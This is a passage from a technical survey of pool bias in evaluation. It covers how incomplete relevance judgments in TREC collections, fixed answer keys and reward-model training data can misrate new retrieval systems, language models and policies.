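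The comparison between the two collections is not decisive by itself, because they had different judges and somewhat different kinds of document. Document type can affect titlestat a lot. For the topics that TREC-8 used with both news and web pages, titlestat was 0.688 for the relevant news documents and 0.850 for the relevant web pages, even though Buckley and colleagues looked for missing relevant web pages and found very few. The unusual run gives more direct evidence. Its unique relevant documents had a titlestat of only 0.530, so AQUAINT did contain relevant documents with fewer title words, and 49 other runs had not added them to the pool.

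This bias can only lower a new method's score, so Buckley and colleagues trust gains over published results on such a collection. But if a new method shows no gain, the collection may be the reason. Their example is a system that searches for concepts instead of specific words.

### Leaving out a whole kind of system

Neural retrieval models resemble that example because they can match a query to a document that shares few of its words. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when no neural model contributes to the pool.

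Yilmaz and colleagues used the two tasks of a 2019 TREC track, in which systems searched for whole documents or for short passages. Eleven runs in each task were traditional, meaning mostly word-matching, while 27 document runs and 26 passage runs were neural. The real pool held the top ten results of every run for 43 queries. They built smaller pools from a random half of the traditional runs, keeping all of a group's runs together, and used them to rank the runs left out. They repeated this with ten random splits, then did the same with half of the neural runs. The figures below are the average Kendall's tau between these rankings and those from the real pool. The first measure is nDCG over the top ten results, and the second is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant result.

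| Task and pool | nDCG, unseen traditional runs | nDCG, unseen neural runs | nDCG, all unseen runs | MRR, all unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, traditional pool | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Documents, neural pool | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Passages, traditional pool | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Passages, neural pool | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With a traditional pool, the MRR ranking was no better than a random order. MRR is fragile because it depends on a single document. If the first relevant result has no judgment and the next one is at rank 2, a query's score drops from 1 to 0.5. The nDCG rankings were more reliable, but still much worse for neural runs than for traditional ones. Plots of individual pools showed that neural runs tended to be underrated. Because the ten best systems in each task were neural, underrating them could lead a researcher to prefer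 the worse system.

Neural pools ranked even traditional runs at least as well as traditional pools did, but the comparison is unfair because the neural pools drew on 13 or 14 runs (half of 27) and the traditional pools on only five or six (half of 11). Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the number and variety of runs may explain part of their results. Pool size can't easily explain why the same traditional pools ranked unseen traditional runs better than unseen neural ones, though the neural runs may also have been harder to separate because their scores were closer together. The pools were also very shallow. The TREC-8 collection was pooled much more deeply, and when TREC assessors later judged what neural systems returned from it, the ranking of systems barely changed.

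Carterette and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of variety in the pool from the effect of the amount of judging. Using 74 runs that 18 universities and companies had submitted to TREC's 2004 web track, they built pools from the runs of a few randomly chosen organizations and ranked runs from the others. They predicted the relevance of unjudged documents from their similarity to judged ones, so their figures do not show what happens when unjudged documents count as irrelevant.

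| Sites in the pool | Results taken from each run | Judgments | Kendall's tau for unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7,200 to 7,367 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 7,287 | 0.96 |

A pool with a few results from each of five sites ranked unseen systems better than a pool with many results from one site, and the two took nearly the same effort to judge.

### What the test misses

A biased collection can pass the leave-out test if the pooled systems are all alike. The TREC 2005 terabyte collection has 25 million web pages, and the track required participants to submit a run that searched with only the title words. Titlestat was still about 0.8 at rank 100, where pooling stopped, and 0.898 for the known relevant documents. Yet the average loss in the leave-out test was 3.9%, little more than in AQUAINT. Buckley and colleagues think that the collection is probably biased and that the test did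 not detect this because every pooled run shared the bias. They describe their evidence as circumstantial, since nobody submitted a run like the one that exposed the bias in AQUAINT.

Leaving out one system also has less effect when a similar system stays in the pool. If a second group had built queries from old relevant documents, both groups would have found many of the 405 unique finds, and the loss for each would have looked small. That would be a fair result for that collection, but it wouldn't show what happens when a whole approach is missing. Yilmaz and colleagues could remove a whole approach only because neural systems had already contributed to the 2019 pools, and neither design can test a system that hasn't been built.

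The test also leaves out part of the error. If the removed run ranked some relevant documents below the pool depth and no other run added them to the pool, they count as non-relevant in both scorings. The test measures how much a run's score gains from contributing to the pool, which may be less than the distance from the true score.

Some collections have no unique finds to remove. For TREC's Deep Learning track in 2019 and 2020, the organizers started with shallow pools, then used software that learned from the judgments so far to suggest more documents to judge. A document may therefore enter the judged set without belonging to any one team. Voorhees reports an alternative test that removes a team and repeats the whole process. The software found most of the missing documents again, and only one of 5,760 comparisons gave a tau below 0.92. She adds that there is still no known way to prove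 that a set of judgments is unbiased.

### Leaving one model family out of reward data

The same test should work for reward models, with a family of AI models in place of a research group:

1. Collect outputs from several families for the same prompts, and have people compare them, both within and across families.
2. Set aside some prompts for testing. From the rest, delete every comparison that includes an output of family F.
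3. Train a reward model on what remains. Train a second one on the same number of comparisons, chosen at random with F included.
4. Have both score the outputs for the test prompts, and compare the results with the human judgments.
5. Repeat for each family.

The second reward model is a control. Suppose people prefer F's output to another family's 55% of the time, the control predicts 54%, and the reward model trained without F predicts 47%. Leaving F out lowered the prediction by seven points, and the control also has the remaining one-point error. An answer key needs no training, so the tester only has to delete the entries that came from F alone and rescore.

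Step 4 needs comparisons between F and other families as well as within F. If a reward model added 2 to the score of every output from F, its accuracy within F could still be perfect, because the order of F's outputs would not change. But it would greatly overrate F as a policy. Pool bias also misrates a family as a whole, so only comparisons with other families can show its direction.

The tester also has to decide what belongs to F. A model trained on F's outputs may write like F, so leaving it in the data would weaken the test, just as leaving in a second variant of a search engine does. The reward model may also descend from F. Malik and colleagues scored the outputs of eight models on 977 prompts and found that reward models rated outputs from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also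 favored Tulu's outputs more than those trained on another data set did. These results are consistent with a bias against families missing from the data. However, the study compared the reward models with each other and had no human judgments of the same outputs, so it doesn't show which reward models were wrong.

No published study seems to have dropped one language-model family from human preference data, retrained a reward model and checked the result against human judgments, though Nelson and colleagues reported related leave-one-family-out figures in 2026. In the closest match, *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues trained a small neural network called ADEM to predict how people would rate replies in Twitter conversations. The 4,104 replies came from two retrieval systems, one generative model and people. Lowe and colleagues left out each source in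 turn, retrained the network and tested it on the missing source.

| Source left out | Correlation with human ratings of that source | Correlation on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (retrieval) | 0.196 | 0.409 |
| Dual Encoder (retrieval) | 0.027 | 0.373 |
| HRED (generative) | 0.148 | 0.396 |
| People | 0.148 | 0.298 |
| Average | 0.130 | 0.369 |

Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM generalizes to every source except the Dual Encoder. That is generous, since the correlations for HRED and for people were not significant at the 5% level. But comparing the average of 0.130 with the 0.436 that ADEM reached on the whole test set after training on every source would understate how well it generalizes. Part of the 0.436 comes from recognizing that some sources are better than others, which can't help within one source. A fair comparison would need ADEM's correlation within each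 source after training on that source, and that figure is missing. A fair comparison is possible on the whole test set, where removing a random quarter of the training data gave a correlation of 0.384. Leaving out a source lowered the correlation by only 0.015 more on average.

In *How to Evaluate the Next System*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) made the missing comparison for a similar network, using replies to posts on a Chinese forum. They trained the network on one source of replies and applied it to four others. They also trained a separate network on each source, and another on all five in turn. The table gives each network's rank correlation with human ratings.

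| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on source 1 only | 0.370 | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.129 |
| Trained on the tested source only | 0.370 | 0.488 | 0.459 | 0.337 | 0.164 |
| Trained on each source in turn, up to the tested one | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.449 | 0.345 | 0.380 |

For sources 2 to 4, training on the source itself roughly doubled the correlation. For source 5, training on its replies alone hardly helped, but adding them to what the network had learned from the other four nearly tripled the correlation. The drop from 0.370 to 0.129 along the top row therefore reflects both how unfamiliar a source is and how hard it is to rate.

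Both experiments used small recurrent networks that predate today's language models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest modern evidence in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used three training methods to train three language models as judges, which had to pick the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. One training set contained answers from four older or weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and another contained answers from five newer or stronger ones, such as Gemma 3 12B.

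All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers. This drop could mean only that the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers is a better test because the test answers stay the same. It improved accuracy in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 percentage points, with the smallest gains under plain supervised training. On the weaker models' answers, judges trained on either set did about equally well.

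Singh and colleagues grouped the models by strength. The Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families each appear in both groups, so the results don't show what happens when a whole family is missing. The labels came from known answers instead of human preferences, and each pair consisted of a right and a wrong answer from the same model. A judge that overrated or underrated every answer from a newer model could still choose correctly within each pair, so the accuracy figures cannot show a bias for or against newer models.

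## Studies that went back and judged what new systems returned

A leave-out test uses an old system to stand in for a new one, so it can reveal only documents that somebody has already judged. Re-judging is stronger evidence because people read and judge what the new system returned. Counting unjudged items as bad lowers a system's score by uq, where u is the unjudged share of its results and q is the share of those unjudged results that are good. An evaluator can count u without new judgments but needs them to find q.

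The ranking of two systems is reliable if uq is small for both or about the same for both. Retrieval researchers have found collections that meet each condition, and others where new systems lost much more than old ones.

### Neural search on a collection from 1999

Many researchers doubted that the TREC-8 collection could fairly score neural models, because they expected these models to return relevant documents that nobody had judged. Voorhees and colleagues tested this with five new runs. Two used BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, and one of them, BM25 + RM3, also added words from the top results to the query. The other three were neural: monoBERT, which reordered BM25's results; TCT-ColBERT, a dense retrieval model like ANCE; and uniCOIL, which used learned weights for words.

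Judging only the new runs' documents could have biased the collection toward those runs. Voorhees and colleagues therefore pooled the top 50 results of the five new runs with those of 52 old TREC-8 submissions that had never contributed to the pool. Removing the documents that already had judgments left 3,842. The assessors did not know which system had returned which document. They first read the 1999 judgments for each topic to learn how strict the original judge had been.

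They marked 158 of the 3,842 documents relevant, or 4%, and found none for 18 of the 50 topics. The original judgments contained 4,728 relevant documents, so the total grew by only 3%.

| Run | Rank of 134, original judgments | Rank of 134, expanded judgments | MAP, original judgments | MAP, expanded judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3 | 50 | 50 | 0.2750 | 0.2721 |
| monoBERT | 52 | 51 | 0.2728 | 0.2721 |
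| BM25 | 76 | 74 | 0.2515 | 0.2497 |
| uniCOIL | 85 | 84 | 0.2343 | 0.2325 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 96 | 96 | 0.2209 | 0.2198 |

The scores fell slightly because there were now more relevant documents to find. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.993 for MAP and 0.999 for precision at 10. Tau can stay high even when one run's rank changes a lot, so the ranks in the table are better evidence. In the table, no new run moved more than two places.

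The monoBERT and TCT-ColBERT runs each returned 23 of the newly found relevant documents, the most of any run but fewer than one for every two topics. Results on single topics could change more. On topic 432, which had 28 known relevant documents and gained four, the monoBERT run rose 53 places, although its average precision was poor both before (0.002) and after (0.019).

The neural models were trained on a different collection, MS MARCO, and Voorhees and colleagues did not adapt them to TREC-8. Two of the three scored below plain BM25. Voorhees and colleagues call the lack of adaptation a weakness of the design, since adapted models would have been more effective and might have found more unjudged relevant documents. The monoBERT run was also a weak test of novelty because it could only reorder the documents BM25 had returned.

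They also concede that some other method, which they call "magical", might still get an unfair score. It would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on enough topics to change its average. They consider this unlikely, but it could be ruled out only by judging the whole collection. They limit their conclusion to TREC-8 and collections built in the same way.

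People contributed an unusual amount to the searching in TREC-8. Thirteen of the 129 original submissions were manual, meaning that a person had intervened, for example by rewording queries or reading results and searching again. Of the relevant documents in the original pool, 1,131, almost a quarter, came only from manual runs. Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and tried to recover them by pooling the top 100 results of the new runs and of the automatic runs left out in 1999. They recovered fewer than 100. TCT-ColBERT found 50 of them and BM25 + RM3 found two, so the neural models did search somewhat differently, but they missed most of what people had found.

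Losing the documents that only the manual runs had found hardly changed the ranking, with a tau of 0.982 for MAP. The manual runs were good enough to still rank highest without them, and the automatic runs had not returned them. The loss would matter more for a new system that found many of these documents but was otherwise average.

### Search collections that undervalued new systems

The true scores for ANCE, ColBERT and TAS-B on TREC-COVID, used earlier to test bootstrapping, come from *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark that combines 18 retrieval data sets. *BEIR* judged 980 documents that nine systems had returned from TREC-COVID, with the system names hidden. The new judgments raised BM25's score only from 0.656 to 0.668, and that of docT5query, another word-matching system, from 0.713 to 0.714. ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, which moved it from fifth place to joint second.

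Too little judging can't fully explain the bias, because a large pool drawn from many teams can still favor word matching. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* reports 69,318 judgments on 50 topics, drawn from the submissions of 92 teams. That is about 1,400 judgments per topic, close to the 1,700 in TREC-8.

In Touché 2020, a collection of arguments from debating websites, far more judgments were missing, but filling them in changed the ranking less. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020* (2024) tested BM25 and five neural models on it. After the researchers removed very short documents, which were mostly worthless, 52% to 68% of each system's top ten results had no judgment. They hired people with debating experience to judge 1,064 of these documents, and 78% were relevant.

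| System | Unjudged in top ten | nDCG before | nDCG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 52% | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 63% | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| DRAGON+ | 64% | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| SPLADEv2 | 63% | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| TAS-B | 68% | 0.306 | 0.682 |
| Contriever | 66% | 0.303 | 0.650 |

The old scores were far too low for every system, including BM25. Missing judgments had lowered the neural models' scores somewhat more, but with the new judgments BM25's lead over the next best system shrank only from 0.105 to 0.067, and two of the 15 pairs of systems changed order. The researchers had suspected that missing judgments explained why neural models did badly on Touché, but the new results show that they were at most a small part of the reason.

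MS MARCO has much sparser labels. It contains 8.8 million passages from web pages, and 94% of the 6,980 queries in its development set have a single passage labeled as relevant. For each query, an assessor looked at ten passages extracted from Bing's results and labeled one that contained an answer. The assessor did not have to find every answer or the best one. The MS MARCO leaderboard nevertheless scored systems by how high they ranked the labeled passage, using mean reciprocal rank.

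Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, tested whether people would prefer the labeled passage to a newer system's first result. They used a neural ranker that had by then dropped to 30th on the leaderboard. Its first result differed from the labeled passage on 5,112 queries. Crowd workers saw the two passages side by side and chose the ranker's as the better answer to the question 58.6% of the time.

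For the other 1,868 queries, where the ranker's first result was the labeled passage, workers compared it with the ranker's second result. They preferred the labeled passage 65.7% of the time. If it was the best passage in each case, workers chose wrongly about a third of the time. But random errors would pull the results toward 50%, so they can't explain a clear preference for the ranker's result over the labeled passage.

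Arabzadeh and colleagues then took 500 queries, combined the first results of 12 systems with the labeled passages, and had workers compare every pair of passages for each query. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. They rescored 16 systems, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.65. The order changed most among the ten systems that had scored highest under the old labels, where the two rankings disagree on 19 of 45 pairs, a tau of 0.16. The first system fell to seventh, and the third, which used an unusual training method, rose to first. A hypothetical system that always ranked the old labeled passage first would have scored 1 under the old labels and 0.33 under the new ones.

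This experiment both added passages that the original assessors had never seen and asked which answer was better instead of whether a passage contained an answer. The fall in tau is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of missing labels alone. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) separates these effects better by varying how the single label was chosen from the relevant passages. Choosing it at random could still give a reliable ranking. When the label was the passage that systems returned most often, tau fell to 0.70, meaning that about 15% of pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Choosing labels from an existing system's results came closer to this biased choice than to a random one.

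Some of the change may also come from using different judges. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new people rejudge documents from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning pool. The new judges often disagreed with the original ones, but tau between the system rankings under the old and new judgments was about 0.88 to 0.90. By this rough standard, the change in TREC-8 was negligible and the change in MS MARCO was large. Parry and colleagues also found that some rankers built on or trained by large language models dropped in rank under the new judgments. They suspect that years of tuning have fitted systems to the original judges' opinions, which would make an old collection too generous to some new systems.

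### Answers that a fixed list marked wrong

Question-answering benchmarks usually come with a short list of accepted answers, and a program marks everything else wrong. A good answer missing from the list therefore gets no credit, as happens with pool bias. For the benchmark NQ-open, this error is not strictly pool bias, because the list comes from human annotators rather than pooled models.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 301 NQ-open questions from 12 models for *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. Ten of the models looked up passages and extracted or wrote an answer. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, one of which was given 64 example questions and answers first. Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third person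 settled the 202 disagreements.

| Model | Matches the list | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

Scoring by the list ranked the two InstructGPT versions last. Human grading put the version with examples first and the other level with the fourth-best system. Tau between the two rankings was 0.23 across all 12 models, but about 0.65 without the two InstructGPT versions, so much of the disagreement concerns the systems least like those the benchmark usually scored.

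The examples raised InstructGPT's list score by 21 points but its human score by only four, so the model probably learned mostly the expected format from them. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 493 correct answers that the list had rejected. Half meant the same as a listed answer, such as a full sentence containing "1995" where the list had only "1995". Another 21% answered questions with several possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the listed answer. Only some of the rejected answers were new in substance rather than known answers in an unfamiliar form.

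A more flexible list of accepted answers helps with that problem. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the test with seven models on 444 older TREC questions whose accepted answers are written as patterns that allow for different wordings. The patterns still missed correct answers, lowering scores by an average of 9.9 points, but human grading changed the models' ranking only by swapping the two versions of InstructGPT.

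*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that the effect of replacing list matching with human grading depends on the benchmark. On Natural Questions, human grading changed the ranking of the five models, and one model moved from fifth to third as its score rose from 50.7% to 70.3%. On TriviaQA, the ranking stayed the same and no score rose by more than five points.

These models are now old, but fixed answers still cause the same problem. On 3,040 of 3,800 questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), none of five models reproduced the reference answer exactly, so exact matching would give them all zero. Physicians accepted 59% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16% of those from the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

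### Recent audits of answer keys

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in real software and pass hidden tests. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, and in 35.5% the tests required implementation details that a working solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer had used. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used a different one failed.

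Those tests favor a model that writes code like the original programmer's, and some models had probably seen that code in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 35.5% is about 49 tasks, or a tenth of the full set. OpenAI did not rescore models on corrected tests, so the effect on their ranking is unknown.

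Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) rescored models in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, where physicists checked answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 cases to flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

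Their cleanest comparison is on CMT-Benchmark, which kept 49 of its 50 questions and the same grader, though the physicists repaired 29 of the questions. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, Claude Fable 5 from 53.5% to 85.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 50.5% to 78.1%, so their ranking did not change. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of the three to first, but by only 0.3 points. That reversal is weak evidence, because the physicists looked for flawed PHYBench questions only among those that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed every time. Removing flawed questions found this way raises that model's score more than the other models' scores. Voorhees and colleagues avoided a similar bias by pooling many old runs with the new ones.

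Two papers from November 2026 show how much a single scoring error can change results. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), correcting the program that graded tax-law answers in LegalBench, an existing legal benchmark, raised the number accepted from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for the same answers. A second correction, for questions whose reference answer is zero, added four more for each model. Together, the corrections moved the leading model, which had been ahead by only one answer, to last of the three. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) describes a wrong reference value copied from a published paper. Twelve models gave the correct value and scored 49.82%, while two gave the wrong value and scored 100%.

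The audits by OpenAI and by Ansari and colleagues looked for good answers that had failed, so they were much less likely to find bad answers that had passed. The corrected scores could therefore still be too high for some models.

### Why some judged sets hold up

How deep a pool needs to be depends mainly on how many relevant documents there are. TREC-8 has about 95 known relevant documents per topic, and its judges read about 18 documents for each relevant one. The people who wrote the topics also ran trial searches beforehand and chose topics with fairly few relevant documents. The 2021 TREC Deep Learning track used a much larger collection. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) reports that judges ran out of budget before they had found an adequate sample of the relevant documents for most topics, and concludes that the collection was not reusable. The standard tests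 of a collection's quality also failed, because they depend on the systems' scores.

Having many systems helps only if they find different things. TREC-COVID had many teams but still undervalued systems that did not rely on word matching. Word matching had also skewed the AQUAINT pool. In TREC-8, people who reworded queries and followed up on results found documents that almost no automatic system returned, even two decades later. A fixed answer list draws on neither different systems nor human searchers, so it has variety only if somebody deliberately adds alternatives.

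AI outputs are easier to evaluate when a question has one short correct answer. That answer may be worded in many ways, but there are few different answers to find, so better matching can remove most of the error. A request for advice, an essay or a computer program can have a huge number of good answers. Preference data with two or four responses per prompt cannot cover them the way TREC-8's judges covered the relevant documents, and people rarely search for good responses that the sampled models missed. If an evaluator used those responses as a fixed key, we would expect results more like MS MARCO's than TREC-8's, with the largest errors for policies that are both good and unusual. The nearest equivalent to a manual run would be asking people to write good answers unlike the sampled ones, though we are only inferring from TREC-8 that this would help AI evaluation.

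Reward models need their own re-judging studies, because they can overrate a new output as well as underrate it. An evaluator could sample outputs from old and new policies on the same prompts, have people compare them without knowing their source, and check the reward model's preferences against theirs. The sample would have to include outputs the reward model scored highly as well as poorly. Otherwise the study could find good outputs it had underrated but would miss bad ones it had overrated.

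## Tests of whether reward-model benchmarks predict results for other policies

A reward-model benchmark is a judged pool. RewardBench 2 measures how accurately a reward model sorts a fixed set of responses, but a developer training a new policy needs to know how well the reward model will sort that policy's responses. Retrieval research gives reason to expect a gap between performance on the two sets. Yilmaz and colleagues found that pools from word-matching systems ranked unseen neural systems less reliably than pools from neural systems did. Researchers can test for the gap by scoring many reward models on a benchmark, using each one with a real policy, and checking whether the models with higher scores give better results.

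### RewardBench 2 scores against best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran this check for both ways of using a reward model. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven standard tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt, and the researchers graded its picks. The grades correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

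That result is strong, but it covers only one policy, and that policy was hardly novel. The benchmark included responses from the finished Tulu 3 8B model, which is a later stage of the same training recipe. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies but dropped them because so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

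The PPO runs all started from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT policy and used 17 different reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
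| Three matched, trained on deliberately flipped labels | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Three with a different base model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 72.6, 72.1, 69.5 | 56.4, 55.7, 54.7 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |
| Two trained on data with different prompts | 67.1, 65.8 | 50.0, 49.2 | 57.0, 58.5 |

The nine ordinary matched reward models differed by up to almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their results after PPO showed no visible difference. The benchmark did identify the three bad models, which had flipped labels. But it gave its highest scores to the Llama-based reward models, which improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Without the flipped-label models, benchmark scores correlate at about 0.65 with best-of-16 scores and about −0.72 with PPO scores. The negative correlation depends heavily on which reward models the researchers chose to include, so it doesn't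 show how benchmarks behave in general. Other benchmarks had the same problem. For example, the original RewardBench scored all five mismatched reward models above every matched one.

The experiment doesn't directly test the effect of whose outputs were judged, though the result looks like pool bias. The mismatch was in the reward model's base model or its training prompts. All three Llama-based reward models fell short even though they were trained on the Tulu preference data, which included judged responses from the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The two reward models in the last row were trained only on another collection, Skywork, which differed in both its prompts and the sources of its responses, so either difference could explain their shortfall of one to four points.

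The Llama-based reward models were also the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's samples, so they could evidently judge its outputs, and the problem appeared only in training. The policy may have drifted toward outputs that they overrated, or their scores may have been a poor training signal from the start.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank responses well and still be hard to learn from. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly is the best possible one for this method. PPO and related algorithms also use the size of the differences between scores, so training barely changes a policy if all its likely responses to a prompt get nearly the same score.

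Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three responses whose true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 has perfect accuracy. Another that scores them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. But the variance of its scores is 900 times as large, so the policy learns much faster to prefer the best response. Developers often rescale a reward model's scores, but using one scaling factor for all prompts can't fix scores that are too close together on only some prompts.

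Razin and colleagues show that the training time t needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound of the form

$$t \geq c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and c depends on the size of the gain, the penalty for drifting and the network. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times as long. The variance is over the policy's own outputs, so it depends on the policy as well as on the reward model.

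No single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. The proof uses two excellent responses, A and B. One reward model gives a high score to A and the same low score to everything else, and another does this for B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B learns quickly from the reward model that favors A and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A. Both policies start with the same average true reward, so their initial quality does not explain the difference. The policies in the proof have a separate adjustable probability for every possible output, which makes them much simpler than a real language model.

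To see whether this matters in practice, Razin and colleagues trained six small policies with four public reward models and used a fifth, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. The table shows the gain in ArmoRM's score after training. "SFT" marks policies the researchers had fine-tuned on example answers.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
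| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, though less than the theorem might suggest. Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would have worked reasonably well here, since it gave the largest gain for four of the six policies, including all three of the larger ones. The clearest exception was Llama 3.2 1B SFT, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain despite its low benchmark score. That lead disappeared under another training algorithm, GRPO, where all four gains were between 0.274 and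 0.290.

### Changing whose outputs a reward model learns from

Razin and colleagues also tested something much closer to pool bias. They trained five reward models, all from the same base model, on 33,135 prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference data set. For a share of the prompts that ranged from 100% down to 0% across the models, they replaced UltraFeedback's pair of responses with two from Pythia 2.8B, the policy they planned to train. ArmoRM labeled every pair.

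| Prompts with the policy's own responses | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Variance of scores on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so leaving out the policy's responses removed almost half of the reward model's advantage over guessing on that policy. A benchmark made of UltraFeedback responses would have ranked the five reward models almost backwards, with a Kendall's tau of −0.8 against their accuracy on the policy's responses. The reward model with a half-and-half mixture did nearly as well as the best model on each kind of response.

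Three variations of the experiment used a smaller policy, different fine-tuning or a different stand-in for the truth. In these, leaving the policy's responses out of the reward model's training data lowered its accuracy on them by 10 to 14 percentage points. The drop was largest when the policy had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's own preferred responses, even though this should have made its writing more like the responses the reward model was trained on. Similar training data evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model will judge two sets of outputs equally well.

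Familiarity with the policy's writing may be only part of the explanation. Two responses from one small model are probably closer in quality than a pair from UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on such pairs may learn to make finer distinctions. ArmoRM's labels also don't measure how people would judge the responses. Because both responses in each test pair came from the same source, accuracy doesn't measure whether a reward model overrated or underrated the policy as a whole.

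### Changing whose outputs the benchmark contains

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had already found that a benchmark made from the policy's own outputs does not consistently predict training results better than one made from other models' outputs. It should do so if a reward model's accuracy depends so much on the source of the responses.

They could not collect human judgments of millions of responses, so they built an artificial setting in which one reward model stands in for the truth:

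1. Train ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each.
2. Treat one reward model as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Give each of the ten a turn as the truth, which makes 90 combinations.
3. Measure how often each imperfect reward model agrees with the true one about pairs of responses in RewardBench.
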